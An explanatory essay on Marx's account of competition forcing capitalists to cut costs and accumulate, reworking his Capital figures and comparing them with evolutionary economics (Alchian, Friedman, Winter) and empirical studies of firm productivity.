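# Marx on the coercive laws of competition and capitalists as personifications of capital

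## The parts of Marx's economics that the argument needs

Karl Marx (1818–1883) was a German philosopher and economist. His main work, *Capital*, is a theory of how an economy run for profit works, and part of it concerns business owners. Some owners are greedy, some are generous, and some would happily live at a slower pace, but Marx thought they run their businesses in much the same way: they push down costs, get as much work as they can for the wages they pay, and put a large share of their profit back into the firm. He wanted to explain this similarity without assuming that business attracts only one type of person.

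Marx compares the capitalist, by which he means a person who owns capital and puts it to work, with the miser. Both chase wealth for its own sake. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx writes that this is a personal quirk in the miser but "the effect of the social mechanism" in the capitalist. Competition is the part of that mechanism that each capitalist feels directly, as "external coercive laws".

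Marx deliberately set personal differences aside when reasoning this way. In the *Grundrisse*, an earlier set of notebooks, he pointed out that a worker and a king who each spend three shillings on sugar are the same to the seller. When an owner dies, an heir takes his place and the economic relation continues. Marx went on to say that very different processes lie beneath this surface equality between buyers and sellers, but he still asked what a position requires before asking who holds it.

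Most of the argument comes from three texts. Marx wrote the *Grundrisse* ("outlines") in 1857–58 and never published it. He published volume 1 of *Capital* in 1867, the only volume he lived to see in print. His friend and collaborator Friedrich Engels published volume 2 in 1885 and volume 3, which he edited from Marx's drafts, in 1894. Volume 3 contains much of what Marx wrote about competition and profit rates. According to the editors of Marx's collected works, only a chapter titled "Results of the Direct Production Process" and some fragments survive from a third rough draft of volume 1, written in 1863–64.

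### Commodities and value

A commodity, in Marx's sense, is a useful thing that somebody produces for exchange. A farmer who eats his own corn has made something useful but not a commodity. The corn that a medieval peasant handed to his lord as rent wasn't a commodity either, because nobody bought it.

Commodities exchange in definite proportions, such as a certain amount of corn for a certain amount of iron. In *The Two Factors of a Commodity*, the opening section of *Capital*, Marx argued that the two sides of such an exchange must contain an equal amount of something. Corn and iron differ in their physical properties and uses, so the only property they could share, he thought, is that people laboured to produce them. He called this embodied labour the commodity's value and measured it in time.

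Marx held that a commodity's value depends only on socially necessary labour time, which is the time the work takes under normal conditions, with the average skill and intensity of the period. A lazy weaver's cloth is therefore worth no more than a quick one's. His example is the power-loom, which he reckoned had probably halved the labour needed to weave a given quantity of yarn into cloth in England. Hand-loom weavers went on working at their old pace, but an hour of their work now counted as half an hour, and their cloth fell to half its former value. The rule also covers equipment. Marx noted that yarn spun on gold spindles is worth no more than yarn spun on steel ones.

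The value of a producer's goods therefore depends on how everyone else in the trade makes them. The hand-loom weavers worked as they had before, but their product lost half its value. Marx also used the difference between one firm's labour time and the social average to explain why a firm gains by cutting its costs before its rivals do.

### Selling in order to buy, and buying in order to sell

Marx distinguished two ways of using money, and wrote them as formulas in which C stands for a commodity and M for money.

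A peasant sells a quarter of corn (an old measure of grain) for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. This is C–M–C, selling in order to buy. The transaction ends once he has the clothes he wanted. If he sells more corn next month, that is a new transaction with its own purpose.

A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and resells it for £110. He starts and ends with money, so the operation has a purpose only if the two sums differ. If they were equal, he could have kept his £100 and run no risk. Marx therefore wrote the operation as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment. He called the increment surplus value, and he called value that goes through this movement capital. Money or a machine becomes capital only when its owner advances it in order to get back more than he put in.

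The second circuit has no natural stopping point. The peasant's wants limit his selling, at least for the time being, but the merchant has no such limit, because the £110 he ends with is the same kind of thing as the £100 he began with. Any reason he had for turning £100 into £110 is equally a reason for turning £110 into £121. If he spends the money on clothes or locks it in a chest, it stops being capital and does not grow. Marx found the same contrast in Aristotle, who distinguished household management, which is limited by the household's needs, from money-making, which is not. Marx also described value in this circuit as an "automatic subject", a phrase whose meaning his readers still dispute.

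Marx makes only a conditional claim with the formula: *if* somebody aims to expand value, he has as much inducement to expand £110 as £100. A merchant who would rather retire on his £110 is making no mistake. By Marx's definition, he would not be functioning as a capitalist, since a person does so only in so far as his sole motive is to get ever more wealth. But a definition cannot explain why actual owners, who want different things, keep expanding their capital. The explanation needs something that makes it harmful for them to stop, which in Marx's theory is competition.

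### Where the increment comes from

The cotton merchant may have profited just by buying cheap and selling dear, in which case his gain is somebody else's loss. Marx wanted to explain how capitalists as a class can make a profit even when every commodity sells at its full value. His solution was that one commodity, labour-power, creates value when its buyer uses it. Labour-power is a person's capacity to work, as distinct from labour, which is the work itself.

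Labour-power comes onto the market only under certain historical conditions. The worker must be what Marx ironically called "free in the double sense". He is free to sell his capacity to work, since he is nobody's slave, and free of any other means of making a living, since he has no tools, materials or land of his own. He sells his labour-power for a limited time, such as a day.

Like any other commodity, labour-power has a value, which Marx set equal to the labour time needed to produce what the worker lives on. That includes the upkeep of his children, who will replace him, and the cost of any training. It also includes what Marx called a "historical and moral element" beyond the biological minimum, because what workers regard as necessary differs between countries and periods. In his running example, a worker's daily necessities take six hours to produce, and six hours of labour correspond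 to three shillings.

Suppose a capitalist hires a spinner for a day at three shillings. The table gives Marx's figures for working days of six and twelve hours.

| | Six hours | Twelve hours |
|---|---|---|
| Yarn produced | 10 lb | 20 lb |
| Cotton | 10s. | 20s. |
| Wear of the spindle | 2s. | 4s. |
| One day's labour-power | 3s. | 3s. |
| Total advanced | 15s. | 27s. |
| Value of the yarn | 15s. | 30s. |
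| Surplus value | 0 | 3s. |

After six hours of spinning, the product is worth exactly what the capitalist paid out. Marx has him protest, comically, that he advanced his money for the express purpose of making more. But he has bought the spinner's whole day. In the second six hours he pays for more cotton and more wear on the spindle but nothing more for the spinner, who adds another three shillings of value. On Marx's account nobody has cheated anybody, because the worker received the full value of what he sold, even though that value is smaller than the value he can produce in a day.

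Marx called the first six hours, in which the worker replaces the value of his wages, necessary labour, and the second six surplus labour. Production comes between the purchase and the sale in the circuit, so *Capital Volume II* gives the longer formula M–C…P…C′–M′, where P stands for production.

Marx divides a capitalist's outlay into constant and variable capital. Constant capital is what the capitalist spends on materials and equipment, which in Marx's theory only pass their existing value on to the product. Marx held that only labour adds new value, so he called spending on labour-power variable capital. The yarn's value of 30 shillings consists of 24 shillings of constant capital, 3 of variable capital and 3 of surplus value.

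The division gives two measures of the same gain. The rate of surplus value compares the surplus with wages alone, and here it is 3 to 3, or 100%. The rate of profit compares the surplus with the whole outlay, and here it is 3 to 27, or about 11%. Marx also worked through a more realistic case, a mill of 10,000 spindles with weekly costs of £378 for materials, equipment and rent and £52 for wages, and a surplus of £80. The rate of surplus value is about 154%, so in a ten-hour day the spinners cover their wages in just under four hours. The same £80 is a return of under 19% on the owner's whole weekly outlay. Marx used the rate of surplus value to measure exploitation, but an owner deciding where to put his money will look at the rate of profit.

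### Accumulation

A capitalist who makes a surplus can spend it on himself or accumulate it, which means adding it to his capital. In Marx's example, a master spinner advances £10,000, four-fifths of it on cotton, machinery and the like and one-fifth on wages. With a rate of surplus value of 100%, he ends the year with a surplus of £2,000. He invests this in the same proportions and gets a further surplus of £400, which he can invest to get another £80.

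The numbers shrink because Marx was following each new slice of capital separately, while the original £10,000 goes on producing its £2,000 every year. If the spinner reinvests everything, his total capital is £12,000 after one year and £14,400 after two, growing by a fifth annually. If he consumes the whole surplus, his capital stays at £10,000, which Marx called simple reproduction. Most owners fall somewhere in between, and Marx acknowledged that they live better as their firms grow.

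The owner alone decides how to divide the surplus, and Marx called this division "his deliberate act". The theory therefore has to show why owners who are free to choose tend to choose accumulation.

### The standing of the labour theory of value

Most economists today reject the labour theory of value. Marx did not invent it, and Engels, in his introduction to Marx's pamphlet *Wage Labour and Capital*, associated it, apart from restrictions that Marx had added, with economists like David Ricardo. Engels said these earlier economists fell into contradictions when they tried to state the value of labour itself, a difficulty that Marx's distinction between labour and labour-power was meant to remove. Since the 1870s, mainstream economists have explained prices through supply and demand. On this view, the price of a good reflects what buyers will pay for one more unit and what it costs to supply,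 and labour is one cost among several.

One objection to Marx's first step is that corn and iron have more in common than labour. Both are scarce and people want both, and Marx's argument does not rule these properties out very convincingly. Untouched land is also a problem for him, because it sells for a price even though nobody made it.

Another objection concerns profit rates. Take two firms with £500 of capital each and a rate of surplus value of 100%. The first spends £410 on materials and equipment and £90 on wages, so its surplus is £90 and its profit rate is 18%. The second spends £250 on each, so its profit rate is 50%. Investors would move their money from the first trade to the second until the returns converged, which requires the goods to sell at prices that differ from their labour values. Marx knew this, and in volume 3 he argued that competition redistributes surplus value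 among industries while the totals stay the same. Economists have argued about his arithmetic ever since, in a debate known as the transformation problem, and most have concluded that one can work out prices without labour values. Some Marxists defend the theory as it stands. Others read it as an account of the social form that labour takes under capitalism, which would make its record on prices less important.

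Some of Marx's claims depend on his labour theory of value more than others. In *Reviews of Capital*, Engels told readers that he would leave the theory aside as "immaterial" to the vital points of Marx's views on capital, and then explained M–C–M with cotton bought for £1,000 and sold for £1,100. He was right about the formula, which describes money advanced in order to get back more, and which holds wherever the extra comes from. But the claim that profit is unpaid labour rests almost entirely on the theory. The claims about competition fall between these two. The danger to a firm with unusually high costs can be explained in terms of money alone, but Marx usually explained it in terms of labour time, so his worked examples have to be restated in money terms before one can tell how much of them holds without the theory.

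## How competition forces a capitalist to innovate and accumulate

In Marx's main worked example of competition, in chapter 12 of volume 1 of *Capital*, an owner finds a way to double what his workers produce. Marx follows the effect on the owner's costs, price and rivals. The figures are in old British money, with twelve pence (d.) to the shilling (s.) and twenty shillings to the pound.

### The owner who moves first

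At the start, every firm in the trade works the same way. A worker makes 12 articles in a twelve-hour day. Materials and wear on equipment cost 6d. an article, or 6s. a day, and the day's labour adds another 6s. of value, so the articles sell at 1s. each. Marx sets the day's wage at 5s. here (it was 3s. in his spinning example), so the owner gets a surplus of 1s. a day from each worker.

One owner then finds a method that lets each worker make 24 articles a day. The means of production for 24 articles cost 12s., and the worker still adds 6s. of value in twelve hours, so each article made this way contains only 9d. of value. But most firms still use the old method, so the socially necessary labour time has not changed and the article is still worth a shilling.

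If he could sell all 24 at a shilling, he would take 24s. and keep 7s. after paying for materials and wages. But he now has twice as many articles to sell, and Marx assumes he can find the extra buyers only by lowering his price. Marx picks 10d., which is below his rivals' price but above the 9d. each article is worth. At that price he takes 20s. a day, pays out 17s. and keeps 3s.

His surplus per worker has tripled, although the wage and the hours are the same. In Marx's terms, the worker now covers his wage in seven and a half hours instead of ten, because an hour of this unusually productive labour counts for more than an average hour. Marx used the case to answer François Quesnay, an eighteenth-century French economist, who had asked why manufacturers who live by the exchange-value of their goods keep trying to lower it. Marx replied that the owner cares only about the surplus in each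 article, which here rises from 1d. to 1½d. even though the price falls from 12d. to 10d.

Marx noted that an owner who makes shirts cheaper, for example, does not necessarily aim to raise the surplus of employers in general. Cheaper shirts eventually do so by lowering workers' cost of living.

### The owner who stays as he is

Marx wrote that the same law of value, "acting as a coercive law of competition", forces the other owners to adopt the new method. He did not work out their accounts, but his figures make it possible. If a rival keeps the old method and has to match the price of 10d., the 12 articles each worker makes in a day sell for 10s. The rival pays 6s. for means of production and 5s. in wages, so he loses 1s. a day on each worker.

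The table shows one worker's day in each situation. The starting point and the second row are Marx's. The accounts of the two hold-outs and the row in which every firm has adopted the new method follow from his numbers.

| | Articles | Price | Takings | Means of production | Wage | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm uses the old method | 12 | 12d. | 12s. | 6s. | 5s. | 1s. |
| First firm to adopt | 24 | 10d. | 20s. | 12s. | 5s. | 3s. |
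| Rival with the old method | 12 | 10d. | 10s. | 6s. | 5s. | −1s. |
| Every firm has adopted | 24 | 9d. | 18s. | 12s. | 5s. | 1s. |
| Last hold-out | 12 | 9d. | 9s. | 6s. | 5s. | −2s. |

An owner who adopts the new method early raises his surplus from 1s. to 3s., while one who holds out sees his surplus of 1s. turn into a loss. An owner content with his shilling could pass up the gain, but the threat of loss pushes him to adopt the method too, because he can no longer get his shilling by carrying on as before. Marx's argument therefore holds however many owners are unambitious, as long as one ambitious owner, or a newcomer with money to invest, starts the price falling.

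One pressure can also exist without the other. If the pioneer sold all his extra output abroad at a shilling, he would gain without his rivals losing anything. If he held a patent, his rivals would lose and be unable to respond.

The rival's loss depends on the price falling throughout the trade, and a single cheap producer may not bring that about. If he supplies one article in a hundred, most buyers cannot buy from him and will go on paying a shilling elsewhere. Marx allowed for this in *Capital Vol. III*, where the owners with old methods come under pressure once the new method "begins to spread". They must then sell below their price of production, meaning their costs plus an average profit. They need not lose money at first, since on the chapter 12 figures the old method still makes a reduced surplus at any price between 11d. and 12d., and makes a loss only below 11d.

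While the change is under way, firms in the same trade earn very different returns. Palermo (2017), in *Competition*, points out that in Marx's theory the movement of capital between industries tends to equalize their profit rates, but the race to improve methods within an industry keeps making its firms' rates unequal.

Once every firm has adopted the new method, the article is worth 9d. and buyers pay three-quarters of the old price. Every owner, including the pioneer, is back to a surplus of 1s. Nobody can return to the old method, because it would now lose 2s. a day.

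Competition continues after rivals have bought the same machines, for a reason Marx had already given in *Wage Labour and Capital*. The new machines cost more than the old, so an owner has to sell much more, at a lower price, to recover what he paid for them. His rivals need the same extra sales. Each therefore looks for a further improvement rather than waiting for the others to make his machines obsolete.

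### From cutting costs to accumulating

So far, the rival needs a better method but not necessarily a bigger business. But Marx writes in chapter 24 of *Capital* that competition compels the capitalist to keep "constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it". It seems odd that preserving capital should require extending it, because Marx's master spinner could consume his whole surplus every year and still have his £10,000.

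The figures in chapter 12 suggest part of the explanation. Under the old method, an owner lays out 11s. a day on each worker. Under the new one he lays out 17s., because each worker uses twice as much material. If the surplus is still 1s., his return is lower, and Marx drew conclusions from such cases about the general rate of profit. Suppose the owner employs 100 workers and waits 24 working days to recover the money from sales. He then needs £2,040 instead of £1,320, before paying for any new machine. The extra £720 equals 144 days of his old surplus, and if he has spent that surplus as it came in, he does not have the money.

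He could also keep to his £1,320 and employ fewer people. At 17s. a day he can afford about 65 workers, who will make over 1,500 articles a day, compared with the 1,200 his 100 workers used to make. When the price has settled at 9d., he will earn about 65s. a day instead of 100s. His income falls but he isn't ruined, so a cheaper method does not by itself force anyone to accumulate. The argument also needs the claim that the new methods only work above a certain size and that this size keeps rising.

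In chapter 25 of *Capital*, Marx argued that the minimum capital needed to run a business under normal conditions rises as capitalism develops, because machinery, large buildings and an elaborate division of labour are profitable only when many people work together. He estimated that means of production made up half of the capital in spinning at the beginning of the eighteenth century and seven-eighths in his own day. An employer who paid £100 in wages therefore needed £700 for materials and equipment, up from £100. *Capital Vol. III* adds that small capitals can compete in an industry only while its machinery is at an early stage of development, and are shut out once expensive equipment becomes standard.

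As the minimum capital needed to compete rises, a capitalist has to save to stay in the trade. Suppose a master spinner has £10,000, makes 20% profit a year, and needs £15,000 to build an up-to-date mill. If he reinvests all his profit, he has £17,280 after three years and can build one. If he reinvests half, he has to wait until the fifth year, when he has £16,105. If he spends it all, he still has his original £10,000, but that is now too little to be of use in his trade, and he can never build the mill from his own funds.

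A capital of £10,000 may not even keep its value. When a cheaper or better machine comes onto the market, the machines the owner already has lose value, although they run as well as before. His unsold goods lose value too. If the price drops from 12d. to 9d. while he has 1,000 finished articles in his warehouse, he loses £12 10s. *Capital Vol. III* lists this depreciation among the reasons why owners must improve and expand "merely as a means of self-preservation and under penalty of ruin". Marx also wrote that the owner is torn between enjoying his money and saving it, but competition puts the same pressure on him whatever he feels.

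An owner who has saved nothing can try to borrow the missing £5,000, but his rivals can borrow too, so they reach £15,000 sooner than they could by saving. The borrower must also earn enough to pay interest, so he is less able to settle for a small profit than if he had not borrowed. Marx thought credit began as a modest help to accumulation and became "a new and terrible weapon in the battle of competition". In *Wage Labour and Capital*, he also wrote that production on borrowed money makes commercial crises more frequent and more violent.

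### Concentration and centralization

An individual capital can grow when its owner reinvests his surplus, which Marx called concentration. It can also grow by absorbing or merging with existing capitals, which he called centralization. If ten spinners with £10,000 each form a single company, the country has no more capital than before, but one firm now has £100,000.

Concentration is slow because capitals taken together can grow this way only as fast as the wealth of society, and some of the growth goes into new firms. Marx mentioned rich families who divide their property among several heirs, each of whom may set up a separate business. Centralization has neither limit. It can happen by takeover or, more smoothly, by forming a joint-stock company, in which many people put money into one business. Marx thought the world would still have had no railways in his day if it had waited for a few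 individuals to save enough to build them, whereas joint-stock companies raised the money almost at once. In any one industry, centralization would reach its limit when a single capital was left.

Competition drives centralization because firms try to undercut each other's prices. Low prices depend on productivity, other things being equal, and productivity depends on scale, so "the larger capitals beat the smaller". Small owners crowd into trades that large-scale industry has only partly taken over, and their number makes competition there fiercer. Marx wrote that this competition always ends in the ruin of many, whose capital partly passes to the winners and partly disappears. The winners can then invest on a scale that the next group of owners will have to match.

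This argument depends on the link between productivity and scale, and Marx's "always" is too strong. A large firm has no advantage in a trade where a small workshop can produce just as cheaply. Marx himself thought centralization would soon bring down capitalist production if nothing counteracted it, but he said other tendencies continually dispersed capital again.

Centralization can also weaken the competitive pressure that causes it. In the chapter 12 example, the price falls because one capitalist undercuts his rivals, but three or four large firms may find it easy to leave prices alone. Marx similarly worried in *Capital Vol. III* that if a few big, established capitals did all the investing, a large total profit would make up for a low rate of profit, and "the vital flame of production" would go out. The pressure continues only if new rivals keep appearing or the large firms keep competing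 with each other.

### The premises, without the labour theory of value

The argument for cost-cutting needs four premises:

1. Owners depend on selling their product to cover their costs and make an income.
2. At least one rival, whether already in the trade or new to it, can adopt a cheaper method and produce enough with it to bring down the price.
3. Buyers switch to the cheaper seller.
4. An owner who goes on making losses eventually has to leave the trade.

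The argument for accumulation needs two more:

5. The cheaper methods require a larger capital than the old ones, and the minimum keeps rising.
6. An owner can get this capital only by saving his profits, or from people who expect a return out of his future profits.

Someone who rejects the labour theory of value can accept all six. In ordinary terms, an article costs 11d. to make by the old method and 8½d. by the new one. At any price between the two, firms using the new method make a profit and firms using the old one make a loss. Firms with the new method can keep undercutting the others until those firms adopt it or go out of business. The result would be the same whatever lowered the cost, for example if the new method saved coal instead of labour.

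The price at which the process stops does depend on the labour theory. Marx has it stop at 9d., the value of an article that takes an hour and a half of labour. Most economists would expect it to stop when firms using the new method earn a normal return on their capital. If the normal return is the 1s. on 11s. that everyone earned at the start, the price settles at just over 9¼d. Marx also relies on the theory when he says that the pioneer's extra profit comes from his own workers, whose labour creates more value per hour than other people's. On the ordinary view, the extra profit is a temporary reward for having lower costs than his competitors. Neither difference changes the rival's loss of a shilling a day.

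A machine that saves labour does not always lower the capitalist's costs, as an example from volume 3 shows. Engels put the passage in brackets because it went, in some points, beyond what he found in Marx's manuscript. An article costs its producer 20s., made up of 17½s. for materials, ½s. for wear on machinery and 2s. in wages. With a surplus of 2s., its value is 22s. A new machine halves the labour but trebles the wear. Wages fall by 1s. and wear rises by 1s., so the article still costs 20s. to produce, although its value has fallen to 21s. The owner gains nothing from the machine and would have to scrap his existing equipment, so he does not buy it. If wages had been 3s., the machine would have saved him 1½s. in wages for an extra 1s. of wear, giving him a reason to buy it. Competition therefore pushes owners to reduce the costs they pay, which may or may not involve saving labour.

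*The Impact of Profitability, Financial Fragility and Competitive Regime Shifts on Investment* (Crotty and Goldstein 1992) models this pressure using only prices, unit costs and debt. The managers in the model want their firm to grow but also to be safe, because every investment commits them to payments that future sales may not cover. They believe the firm will lose its place in the market unless foreign competitors' price, *P*, exceeds its own unit cost, *U*, by at least a minimum margin, *C*\*. While the margin is wide enough, they expand cautiously with the methods they know. If foreign price cuts push the margin below *C*\*, they borrow to invest in cheaper methods, even though profits have just fallen.

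The chapter 12 figures fit this model quite well. At a price of 12d. and a unit cost of 11d., the margin is 1d., and suppose the managers think they need at least ½d. When the price falls to 10d., the margin is −1d., but the new method can raise it to 1½d. The managers could have made the same investment earlier but didn't, because it means debt, lay-offs and probably a fight with the workforce, and over their planning period it leaves them worse off by their own standards than cautious expansion did before the price fell. They invest now only because cautious expansion no longer protects the firm. *Rethinking Marxian Investment Theory* (Crotty, 1993) called this "coerced investment" and presented it as a reformulation of Marx's theory.

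The model also qualifies Marx's conclusion. Stronger competition pushes the firm to invest by threatening it, but it also discourages investment by reducing profits and making debt more dangerous. Crotty and Goldstein say that theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger. They expect more competition to reduce investment in settled industries, where firms avoid price wars. They tested the model on American manufacturing from 1954 to 1988 and report strong support for it, though 35 years of data from one country is fairly limited evidence for a general law.

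More recent work on American firms suggests that competition usually encourages investment more than it discourages it. In *Declining Competition and Investment in the U.S.*, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2017) looked at competition from Chinese manufacturers, the uneven arrival of new firms in the late 1990s, and large mergers. They found that more competition causes more investment, especially by the leading firms in an industry. *Product Market Competition and Corporate Investment* (2018) reports that firms in competitive industries spend more on both physical capital and research than firms in concentrated ones, and estimates that rising concentration reduced capital spending by 14%, or $110 billion, over a decade. These results do not reveal why firms invest, since a firm could invest more either because it hopes to triple its surplus or because it fears a loss.

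Premise 4 needs the most care, because a firm can lose money on paper for a long time before it closes. Suppose that 2s. of the rival's daily 6s. for means of production is wear on a machine he has already paid for. At a price of 10d. he takes 10s. a day and pays out only 9s. in cash, so he can carry on until the machine wears out, and only then finds that he cannot replace it. Selling up early may be worse. Crotty (2000) argues in *Slow Growth, Destructive Competition, and Low Road Labor Relations* that a firm leaving an industry such as steel, cars or aircraft takes a heavy loss on its equipment, and he cites an estimate that capital leaving the aerospace industry sold for about a third of its replacement cost. A firm in that position would do better to stay and earn 4% on the original cost of its plant than to sell the plant for a third of that cost and earn 10% on the proceeds. Only evidence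 about actual firms can settle how often laggards fail, and how quickly. But an unprofitable firm that stays open also keeps producing, which helps to keep prices low for everyone else in the trade.

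## Whether firms obey the pressure, and what happens to those that do not

Suppose 100 firms weave the same cloth, and 20 of their owners would accept lower profits to give their workers a short day. The price of cloth falls, and some years later every remaining firm works long hours. The 20 owners may have seen bankruptcy coming and lengthened the day. They may have noticed that the profitable firms worked long hours and copied them without clearly understanding why it was profitable. Or they may have kept the short day until they went out of business, leaving 80 firms whose owners never had to change anything.

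Compliance, imitation and selection all end with a trade in which everybody works long hours, so similar behavior among firms does not reveal which process is at work. The processes differ in what happens before then. If owners comply, few firms close, and the 20 go back to the short day as soon as they can afford it. If owners imitate, the change spreads only as fast as they can find out what successful firms do, and they copy some useless habits along with the useful ones. An owner who doesn't much care about profit has no reason to copy anybody. If selection is at work, the 20 lose money but keep the short day until they close, so until then firms in the trade are run in very different ways.

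Marx relied on compliance when he wrote that the threat of ruin makes owners improve their methods, and on selection when he wrote that competition ruins many small capitalists. Compliance requires owners to understand the danger they are in. Selection could operate even if Marx was wrong about how owners think, because it requires only that firms close when they lose money and grow when they make it.

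### Selection without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, removed foresight from the argument almost entirely. He pointed out that an owner who cannot foresee the results of his choices cannot follow an instruction to maximize profit. One plan may offer a higher profit on average but a risk of heavy loss, while another offers a smaller but safer profit. The owner learns only afterwards which would have paid better. But firms that make a profit stay in business, whatever their owners foresaw or intended, and firms that make losses disappear.

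Alchian, an American economist, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only people still moving are on that road. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, although no driver has changed his route. Alchian applied the same reasoning to a rise in wages. Even if every businessman truthfully tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce, firms that happen to use little labour per unit of capital will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will come to use less labour.

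This supports Marx less than it first appears to. In Alchian's account, a firm survives if its profit is above zero, which it can achieve by being better than its actual competitors. He noted that the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. If all 100 weavers gave their workers a short day, none would be in danger, and selection could not start until somebody tried a long one.

A firm's long survival does not prove that it did what competition required. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. An eccentric owner whose firm lasts for decades may have found a good way to run a business, or he may just have been lucky.

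Alchian then reintroduced conscious behaviour. When owners cannot calculate the best course, they copy the visible habits of successful firms, such as a customary markup or a standard advertising budget. They copy imperfectly, and some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements, which others copy. Owners also experiment, but when conditions keep changing they cannot tell whether a better result came from the experiment or from the change in conditions. They then learn little from trial and error except whether their firms have survived.

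In 1953 another American economist, Milton Friedman, argued that businesses that act in a way consistent with maximizing their returns will prosper and expand, while others lose resources and can keep going only with money from outside. He concluded that economists may treat firms "as if" they maximized returns, even if owners act from habit or chance. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) points out that Alchian had claimed less, expecting only that selection would favour the better of the methods that firms had tried, which might not include the best one possible. Like Marx, Friedman thought he could predict what a business would do without knowing what its owner wanted.

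### What selection needs in order to work

Sidney Winter, an economist who began as an admirer of Alchian's idea, spent much of his career asking when Friedman's conclusion would follow. Winter (1987), in *Competition and Selection*, complained that economists mostly used the conclusion as a "crutch" for theories they already held. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalled that his models from 1964 had shown that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

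The first assumption is that firms have lasting habits. Suppose an owner tosses a coin each January to decide between a cheap method and an expensive one. If his firm fails in a year when he used the expensive method, the trade loses an owner who would have used the cheap one half the time, so closing such firms does not make the expensive method rarer. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, traces this point to the economist Edith Penrose, who criticized Alchian's random firms in 1952. Winter answered it by distinguishing what a firm does on a given day from the rule it uses to decide, such as a rule for setting prices. Selection can act only on rules that persist. He and Richard Nelson later called these rules routines.

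The second assumption is that profitable firms reinvest. In Winter's model, firms that make a profit expand, firms that make a loss shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. Growth stops at a price where every remaining firm breaks even. Tokumaru emphasizes that these can include firms that do not maximize profit. For example, an owner who produces the same quantity every year out of habit will survive if that happens to be the quantity with the lowest cost per unit. Economists need the "as if" prediction when demand changes, but it will then fail, because he will carry on as before and a maximizer would not.

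Selection also takes time, and how much depends on whether unusual firms lose money or only grow more slowly. If a trade is split evenly between thrifty firms that grow by 5% a year and easygoing ones that grow by 3%, the thrifty firms will have 55% of the trade after ten years and 90% after about 114. If the best method changes every twenty years, selection this slow never comes close to finishing.

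Losses take effect much faster. Marx's hold-out loses a shilling on every 11s. he spends. If each round of spending and selling takes 24 working days, he loses an eleventh of his remaining capital each round, and half of his original capital in about 175 working days, or roughly seven months.

Even a slowly changing world may not favour the efficient firm, because firms change the conditions under which they compete. Nelson and Winter got their result in favour of maximizers by fixing prices and giving every firm the same technology. Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that if prices respond to which firms are growing, a method that pays well while few firms use it may pay badly once many do. The ranking of methods by profit can then keep changing, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Penrose had similarly argued that owners who face uncertainty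 try to reduce it by acting on their surroundings, so an economist would have to foresee all the reactions to know who will survive.

Blume and Easley describe a result that is more favourable to Marx than to Friedman. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner modelled an owner who maximizes the expected value of the dividends he takes out of his firm. This owner keeps only a limited reserve in the firm, and a run of bad years will eventually exhaust it. An owner who cares only about survival takes out less. Selection therefore favours owners who keep more money in the firm than would maximize their expected dividends, which is roughly how Marx described the capitalist.

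Some firms are also protected from selection. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reviews models in which a weaker strategy survives because it was established early. It also reviews research by William Barnett in which institutional advantages keep large organizations alive without making them strong competitors. Small firms without those advantages have to compete well to survive, so the small survivors were stronger competitors than the large ones.

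### Evidence on productivity and management

American manufacturing plants in the same industry get very different output from the same inputs, which suggests that competition does not quickly force every firm to use the best method. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2011) reports that within narrowly defined industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile with the same measured inputs. Other researchers have found ratios above five in China and India.

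Marx expected some gap in productivity between firms, because they adopt new methods at different times. But the new method in his example produces only 29% more for the same outlay, and the gap between American plants is much wider. Part of that gap is probably measurement error. Most surveys record a plant's sales instead of the number of things it makes, so a plant that charges high prices looks productive. They also miss differences in the quality of workers and materials.

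A single plant's position is less stable than the gap itself. Syverson cited estimates that a plant keeps 60% to 80% of its advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. At those rates, half of it disappears in about one to three years. Some plants always lag, but many of them are not the ones that lagged five years earlier.

Competition does seem to narrow the range of productivity among firms. Ready-mixed concrete is useful for testing this because it hardens in the lorry, so plants compete only with others nearby. Syverson (2004), in *Market Structure and Productivity*, compared local markets in the United States and found that where customers were close together and could easily switch supplier, plants were more productive on average and differed less, mainly because there were fewer very unproductive ones. This is what selection predicts, since a plant with high costs has more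 trouble surviving when there are five others in town than when the next supplier is an hour away.

*Trade Induced Technical Change* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) comes closest to weighing selection against the other two processes. The study followed firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007, and used the removal of quotas on particular textiles and clothing after China joined the World Trade Organization to separate the effect of Chinese competition from other changes. Firms that faced more of this competition adopted more technology, through compliance or imitation, and jobs moved from less advanced firms to more advanced ones. The two effects were about equal in size, and together they accounted for around 14% of the technological upgrading in those countries between 2000 and 2007.

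The finding may not hold in other settings. In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues (2020) found that American firms exposed to Chinese imports produced fewer patents and spent less on research. That fits the warning in Crotty and Goldstein's model that competition can take away the profits a firm needs in order to respond.

Some owners fail to respond because they do not know what they are doing wrong. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in 28 plants owned by 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month examining both the treatment and control plants, then four more months helping only the treatment plants introduce practices such as regular machine maintenance, records of defects and orderly stocks of yarn. Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year,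 and the researchers estimated that profits rose by about $300,000 a year per plant.

These owners wanted profit but were missing chances to make it. Many had never heard of the practices or did not believe they would pay. Imitation had not helped them, and selection was weak for a reason that closely fits Winter's model. The owners trusted only relatives to hold senior jobs, so the number of men in the family limited a firm's growth, and well-run firms did not expand enough to take customers from badly run ones. Tariffs also kept out foreign cloth.

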